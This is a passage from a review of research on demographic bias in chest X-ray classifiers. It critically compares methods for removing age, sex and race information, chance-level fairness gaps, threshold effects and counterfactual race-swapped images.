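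Jones and colleagues then trained 660 models on the eleven combinations of dataset and attribute from the separability study. With unaltered training and test data, suppressing group information left accuracy about the same or lowered it for both groups in every combination. Accuracy fell most where the group was hardest to identify from the images. Jones and colleagues suggest that disease and group features overlap more in those images, so removing the group features damages the disease features.

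They also created three kinds of bias by altering one group's training data. They changed the images, dropped patients to change the disease rate, or changed the labels. They tested all models on unaltered data. Suppression helped the affected group when its images had been changed and the groups were easy to tell apart, but it helped little with the other two kinds of bias. The effect of separability is less certain than it looks, because the highly separable combinations are again all chest X-rays.

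### Shortcut testing

Brown and colleagues developed a test of whether a particular model's unfairness depends on the information it encodes. They trained many networks that encoded different amounts of age information, rather than removing it once, and measured how fairness changed.

Each network had shared layers and two outputs, one for effusion and one for age. During training, errors in the age output led to corrections in the shared layers. Multiplying these corrections by a positive number made the network encode more about age, and a negative number made it encode less. The researchers trained five networks with each of 25 multipliers, for a total of 125 per experiment. They probed every network for age and measured how much its true and false positive rates varied with age.

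They did this with NIH X-rays and with two altered versions of the training data. In the table, a positive correlation means that networks encoding more about age were less fair.

| Training data | Age difference between patients with and without effusion | Correlation between encoding and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.67 |
| Balanced | Removed | −0.12 (not significant) |

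Networks that held similar amounts of age information differed widely in how unfair they were. Among networks whose age probes had an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age after training on the balanced data and by 47% per decade after training on the biased data. Encoding age was harmful when the training data linked age to effusion.

In CheXpert, the test also showed a correlation of 0.47 between race encoding and unfairness in models that detect an enlarged heart. Some of those models were fairer than the ordinary model and just as accurate. For effusion in the original data, however, reducing age encoding improved fairness only slightly and lowered overall performance.

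Brown and colleagues also report a case in which encoding age did not appear to cause a model's unequal error rates. Acne patients in a skin dataset were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients. The model encoded age strongly and missed acne more often in older people, but the correlation between encoding and unfairness was 0.18 and not significant (p = 0.07). This is close to the 0.22 that they accept as evidence of a shortcut for effusion, so the evidence in the two cases is more similar than their conclusions suggest.

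Because the test changes a network during training, it provides stronger evidence than a comparison of existing models. But discouraging a network from encoding age can also damage other features. Brown and colleagues excluded networks with an AUROC below 0.8, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

### Subtracting an attribute from a frozen model

Kim and colleagues left the models unchanged and removed information from their representations. Using MIMIC-CXR, they tested six foundation models, ten findings and 24 patient attributes: age, sex, race, body-mass index and 20 diagnoses from the hospital's records. For each of the 1,440 combinations, they used a method called residualisation:

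1. They fitted a linear regression that predicts each number in the representation from the attribute. For sex, the prediction is almost exactly the average for women or for men.
2. They subtracted the prediction from the patient's actual number. Suppose a number averages 0.3 in women and −0.3 in men. A woman with 0.5 then gets 0.2, a man with 0.1 gets 0.4, and both sexes now average zero.
3. They trained a new linear classifier to detect the finding from the numbers that remained.
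4. They compared its AUROC with that of a classifier trained on the original numbers.

| Attribute removed | How well a probe predicted it (AUROC) | Average loss in detecting findings (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to predict, but removing information about it barely reduced the model's performance. Removing information about heart failure, which was harder to predict, reduced performance the most. Removing information about age reduced it by 0.012.

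The losses depended mainly on how strongly an attribute was associated with the finding. The log odds ratio between the two explained 51% of the variation in the losses, and adding how strongly the models encoded the attribute explained hardly any more. The ranking of attributes was nearly the same in all six models.

A drop in performance after an attribute is removed does not prove that the classifier uses the attribute as a cue. Heart failure often causes effusion, so the average representation of patients with heart failure contains signs of fluid. Subtracting that average removes some of the evidence needed to detect effusion. Kim and colleagues likewise describe their measure as an association rather than a causal effect.

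Removing attributes did not make AUROC more equal between groups. Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and age together lowered overall AUROC by 0.026. The average gap between sexes and between age groups changed by 0.0003, and only 58 of 120 individual gaps narrowed. Removing race changed the average racial gap from 0.071 to 0.070, while removing the two heart conditions widened it to 0.079.

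The method removed only linear information, so a small neural network could still predict sex from the altered representations with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with an AUROC of 0.91. Kim and colleagues repeated the test on five attributes with another method that also removes some nonlinear information. The ranking stayed the same, with sex and race last.

### Erasing age, sex and race together

A later study of CheXpert seems to contradict this result. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, erased age, sex and race from the representations of two foundation models and found that gaps in underdiagnosis between age groups shrank.

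The researchers used LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which changes a representation as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can recover the chosen attributes from the data used to fit the erasure. They then trained small neural networks on the original and erased representations. The table shows each group's underdiagnosis rate minus that of the comparison group, averaged over three runs. For age, the comparison group is patients aged 60 to 80.

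| Group | BiomedCLIP: before / after | RAD-DINO: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.167 / 0.054 | 0.136 / 0.101 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.086 / 0.035 | 0.069 / 0.051 |
| Black patients, compared with White | 0.095 / 0.044 | 0.106 / 0.096 |

For patients under 40, the underdiagnosis gap fell by 0.113 with BiomedCLIP (95% interval 0.073 to 0.153) and by 0.035 with RAD-DINO (0.027 to 0.042). Three runs are too few for precise intervals, but the BiomedCLIP gap shrank in every run. The reduction in the racial gap with BiomedCLIP could be due to chance. For patients over 80, the BiomedCLIP gap went from −0.027 to 0.035, so the model went from underdiagnosing them less often than the comparison group to underdiagnosing them more often. The erasure lowered overall AUROC by about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and 0.01 for RAD-DINO.

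Erasure also left much of the group information in place. A nonlinear probe could still predict sex from RAD-DINO's erased representation with an AUROC of 0.994, compared with 0.998 before erasure. For age, the nonlinear probe's score fell from 0.853 to 0.692 with RAD-DINO and from 0.820 to 0.561 with BiomedCLIP. BiomedCLIP, which lost more age information, also had the larger reduction in the age gap, as expected if that information contributed to the gap, but two models are too few to establish the pattern.

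Askari and Golnari report the gaps rather than each group's rate. A gap can shrink because the model classifies fewer ill young people as healthy or because it classifies more ill older people as healthy. The loss in AUROC makes some harm to the comparison group plausible.

### How large a gap chance would produce

Some apparent gaps cannot shrink because they were never real. In *FRAME*, the first version of their study of racial gaps, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) calculated how large a gap a perfectly fair model would appear to have.

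Researchers often report the gap between the best and worst groups, but chance alone can produce such a gap, as with the languages in toxicity detection. If a model has the same true AUROC in every group, and each group's measured AUROC has a standard error of 0.015, the expected gap is 0.017 with two groups and 0.035 with five. Smaller groups have larger standard errors, which widens the expected gap further.

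Lotfinia and colleagues assumed that every group had the model's overall AUROC, simulated the AUROC that would be measured in each group given its actual number of patients with and without the finding, and recorded the gap between groups. They repeated this 2,000 times for each of the 130 combinations of ten models and 13 findings. The test set held 125,992 chest X-rays from six sources.

| Attribute | Median measured gap (AUROC) | Median gap expected by chance | Median share due to chance | Gaps larger than chance would explain |
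|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.082 | 0.034 | 41% | 79 of 130 |
| Age | 0.066 | 0.014 | 22% | 116 of 130 |

These shares are rough. If two groups really differ by 0.08 and the noise is small, subtracting the gap expected by chance removes part of the real gap, because chance is about as likely to narrow the measured gap as to widen it. But the simulation also underestimates chance gaps, because it treats every X-ray as independent although many patients have several. The racial comparison includes an "other" group, most of whose test images come from hospitals that did not record race, so it is partly a comparison between hospitals.

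Chance probably also affects the racial gaps in the study by Kim and colleagues. Averaged over findings, the AUROCs of the four racial groups ranged from 0.752 to 0.767. But the gap between the best and worst group for a single finding averaged 0.069, so the same group evidently did not always have the lowest AUROC.

Lotfinia and colleagues also checked 89 gaps from nine published studies. Of the 53 gaps in error rates at a threshold, 40 were larger than chance would explain, but only one of the 36 gaps in AUROC was. The underdiagnosis gap across race and sex in MIMIC-CXR, one of the best-known results, was 0.122, while chance would produce about 0.017. The AUROC count is less informative because 20 of the 36 gaps come from a single study of CT scans, and that study had concluded that its training method did not increase discrimination.

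### The threshold and the ranking

The results of removing group information are easier to reconcile if we separate errors at a threshold from ranking within a group. In an invented example, a model classifies a patient as ill if the score is above 0.5.

| | Scores of ill patients | Scores of healthy patients | Ill patients missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.95, 0.80, 0.65, 0.55 | 0.60, 0.45, 0.40, 0.30 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.94 |
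| Group B | 0.75, 0.60, 0.45, 0.35 | 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.94 |
| Group B, plus 0.20 | 0.95, 0.80, 0.65, 0.55 | 0.60, 0.45, 0.40, 0.30 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.94 |

The model misses half of the ill patients in group B and none in group A. Adding 0.20 to every score in group B closes that gap. It does not change the AUROC within group B, because the patients' order stays the same.

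Group information in a representation can shift the scores of a whole group. The last layer computes σ(w·z + b), where z is a patient's representation. If membership of group B adds the same vector u to every representation in that group, it adds w·u to every weighted sum. This can move patients across the threshold, but it cannot change their order within the group. Subtracting u from the group's representations reverses the shift.

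Kim and colleagues tested whether removal narrowed gaps in AUROC. To remove race, they subtracted the same list of numbers from every patient in a racial group. This could not change the AUROC within any group unless the last layer also changed, so only retraining that layer could have affected the gap. The gap's change from 0.071 to 0.070 therefore does not show whether race influenced decisions at a threshold. Gaps at a threshold were larger, with false positive rates differing by 0.14 to 0.17 between groups defined by age or race. Removing heart failure or age is a better test because patients of the same race or sex differ in both, but this did not narrow the AUROC gaps either.

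Askari and Golnari measured errors at a threshold. Younger patients are more often healthy, so a model that recognises age can give them higher scores for "No Finding", which pushes some ill young patients over the threshold. Erasing age reduces this effect. The choice of metric may also explain why shortcut testing, which uses error rates, showed effects of encoding, while Gupta and colleagues found no consistent relationship between encoding and gaps in AUROC.

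In one experiment, *FRAME* added a race signal to a model's features in a direction unrelated to disease. A race probe's AUROC rose from 0.866 to 0.942, but the racial gap in AUROC stayed at 0.077. The algebra above makes this result nearly certain, so it is weak evidence that race information is harmless. In another experiment, *FRAME* deleted disease information from the features of every racial group except the largest. The gap rose to 0.118, and overall AUROC fell by 0.035. On a second model, the deletion left overall AUROC unchanged, so the gap hardly moved.

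They also applied nine correction methods. The table shows how some of them affected the median racial gap in AUROC and the model's overall AUROC.

| Method | Reduction in racial AUROC gap | Loss in overall AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Separate threshold for each group | 0.000 | None |
| LEACE | 0.012 | 0.030 |
| Iterative nullspace projection (repeated linear erasure) | 0.010 | 0.049 |
| Adversarial training | 0.005 | 0.067 |
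| GroupDRO | 0.004 | 0.091 |

For comparison, repeating a model's pretraining with a different random seed changed the gap by a median of 0.012. LEACE can affect the ranking because, besides shifting each group by a constant, it removes differences between patients of the same group along the erased directions, including some that help detect disease.

Using a separate threshold for each group left the AUROC gap unchanged but reduced the racial gap in sensitivity by a median of 0.075 and the gap in false positive rates by a median of 0.069. The median gaps before correction were 0.177 and 0.245. When a gap arises at the threshold, separate thresholds are simpler than erasure and do not reduce accuracy within groups. But a hospital has to know each patient's group to use them, whereas it can apply a fitted LEACE transformation with only the image.

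Neither method avoids the trade-off in the example, where eliminating group B's missed cases added a false alarm. Lowering the "No Finding" scores of young people also means that the model labels more healthy young people as ill. Their scores may also become less accurate as probabilities, since young patients are healthy more often.

Removing group information does not reliably narrow even the gaps in error rates between groups at a decision threshold. In the *FRAME* experiments, adversarial training widened the racial gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate. Yang and colleagues' corrected models closed such gaps in Boston, but often not at other hospitals.

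Closing a gap between groups in how well a model ranks patients requires better information about the disease in the group the model serves worst. The largest improvement in *FRAME* came from pretraining on X-rays paired with their written reports. Compared with pretraining on images alone, this raised the AUROC of the worst-off racial group by about 0.05 but narrowed the racial gap by only 0.013.

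### Changing race in the image

The remaining approach alters the image instead of the model. In *AI alignment in medical imaging*, Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's disease prediction changes when an X-ray is redrawn to look as if it came from a patient of another race. They used X-rays from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR of patients who identified as White, Black or Asian.

An image generator compresses an X-ray into a short code. A second network adjusts the code to remove whatever predicts race, and the generator produces a new X-ray from the adjusted code and a chosen race. The disease model scores the version generated for each race, and a paired statistical test checks whether its predictions depend on the race chosen. Because the test compares versions of the same X-ray, differences between the patients in each racial group do not affect it directly. A separate network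 identified the intended race in 89% to 94% of the generated images.

On artificial data, where they knew the correct answer, the test detected 96.1% of the models that depended clearly on the group. It also flagged 22.0% of those that depended on it little or not at all. They then applied the test to 100 disease models for each X-ray collection:

| Dataset | Strongly biased models detected | Least biased models flagged |
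|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 96.3% | 15.3% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 95.7% | 14.7% |

Some results in the second column are not mistakes, since "least biased" includes models whose predictions changed in up to a fifth of cases. A larger problem is that no patient has two X-rays that differ only in race, so Ma and colleagues had to use their own generator to decide which models were biased. An error in the generator could therefore affect both the test and the answers used to check it. The artificial data provide better evidence that the method works, but they are much simpler than X-rays.

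As in the swap tests on medical exam questions, a changed prediction is not always an error. The test can also detect a shift too small to matter if it uses enough images.

Petersen and colleagues had already raised the main difficulty, deciding what to hold fixed. If a generator turns a woman's X-ray into a man's, it could change the breast tissue, the size of the organs and the typical appearance of the disease, and it is not obvious which of these a fair model should ignore. The problem is harder for race, because Gichoya and colleagues could not identify which parts of an X-ray reveal it. The generator learns whatever distinguishes the racial groups in its training data. If Black patients in that data have fewer effusions or fewer portable X-rays, changing a patient's race to Black may also remove some fluid, which a disease model should respond to, or some traces of the machine.
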